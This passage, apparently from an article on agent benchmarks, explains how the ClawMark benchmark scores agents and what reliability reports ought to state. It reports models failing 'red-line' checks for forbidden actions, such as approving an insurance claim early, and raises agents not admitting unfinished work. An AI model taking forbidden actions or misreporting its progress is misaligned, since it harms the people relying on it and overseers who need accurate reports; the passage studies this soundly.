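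The two figures are also poor measures of harm. *ClawMark* has 55 "red-line" checks for actions that an agent must never take, such as approving an insurance claim before the technical report arrives. Opus completed more tasks than Sonnet but failed three of these checks, while Sonnet failed two. On one project-management task, all seven models failed at least one. The checks are weighted items in the partial score, so an agent can fail one and still score well. *ClawMark* therefore also lists the failures separately.

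### What a report should state

To judge whether an agent is reliable enough to use, a reader needs to know:

- **What counts as a success.** A pass might require every checkpoint or only a score above a threshold.
- **How often the agent repeats its successes.** The report should give the number of attempts per task, and how many tasks the agent completed every time, sometimes and never.
- **How the partial score combines attempts.** An average over all runs and the best of 20 are very different figures.
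- **Which side effects the graders looked for.** The report should count them in successful runs as well as failed ones.
- **What failed runs left behind.** A failed run might change nothing, leave a usable draft or leave a mistake that someone has to reverse. The report should also state whether the agent admitted that it hadn't finished.
- **The test conditions.** These include the model, the software around it, the step limit, any retries and whether the services ever failed.

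The number of attempts limits how much reliability a test can show. An agent with a true success rate of 37% on a task would still pass three attempts in a row about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 86% would pass 20 in a row equally often. To rule out a success rate below 99% with the same confidence, a developer would need about 300 successes in a row. Few benchmarks could run that many attempts on every task, but a company could do it for the one or two tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.
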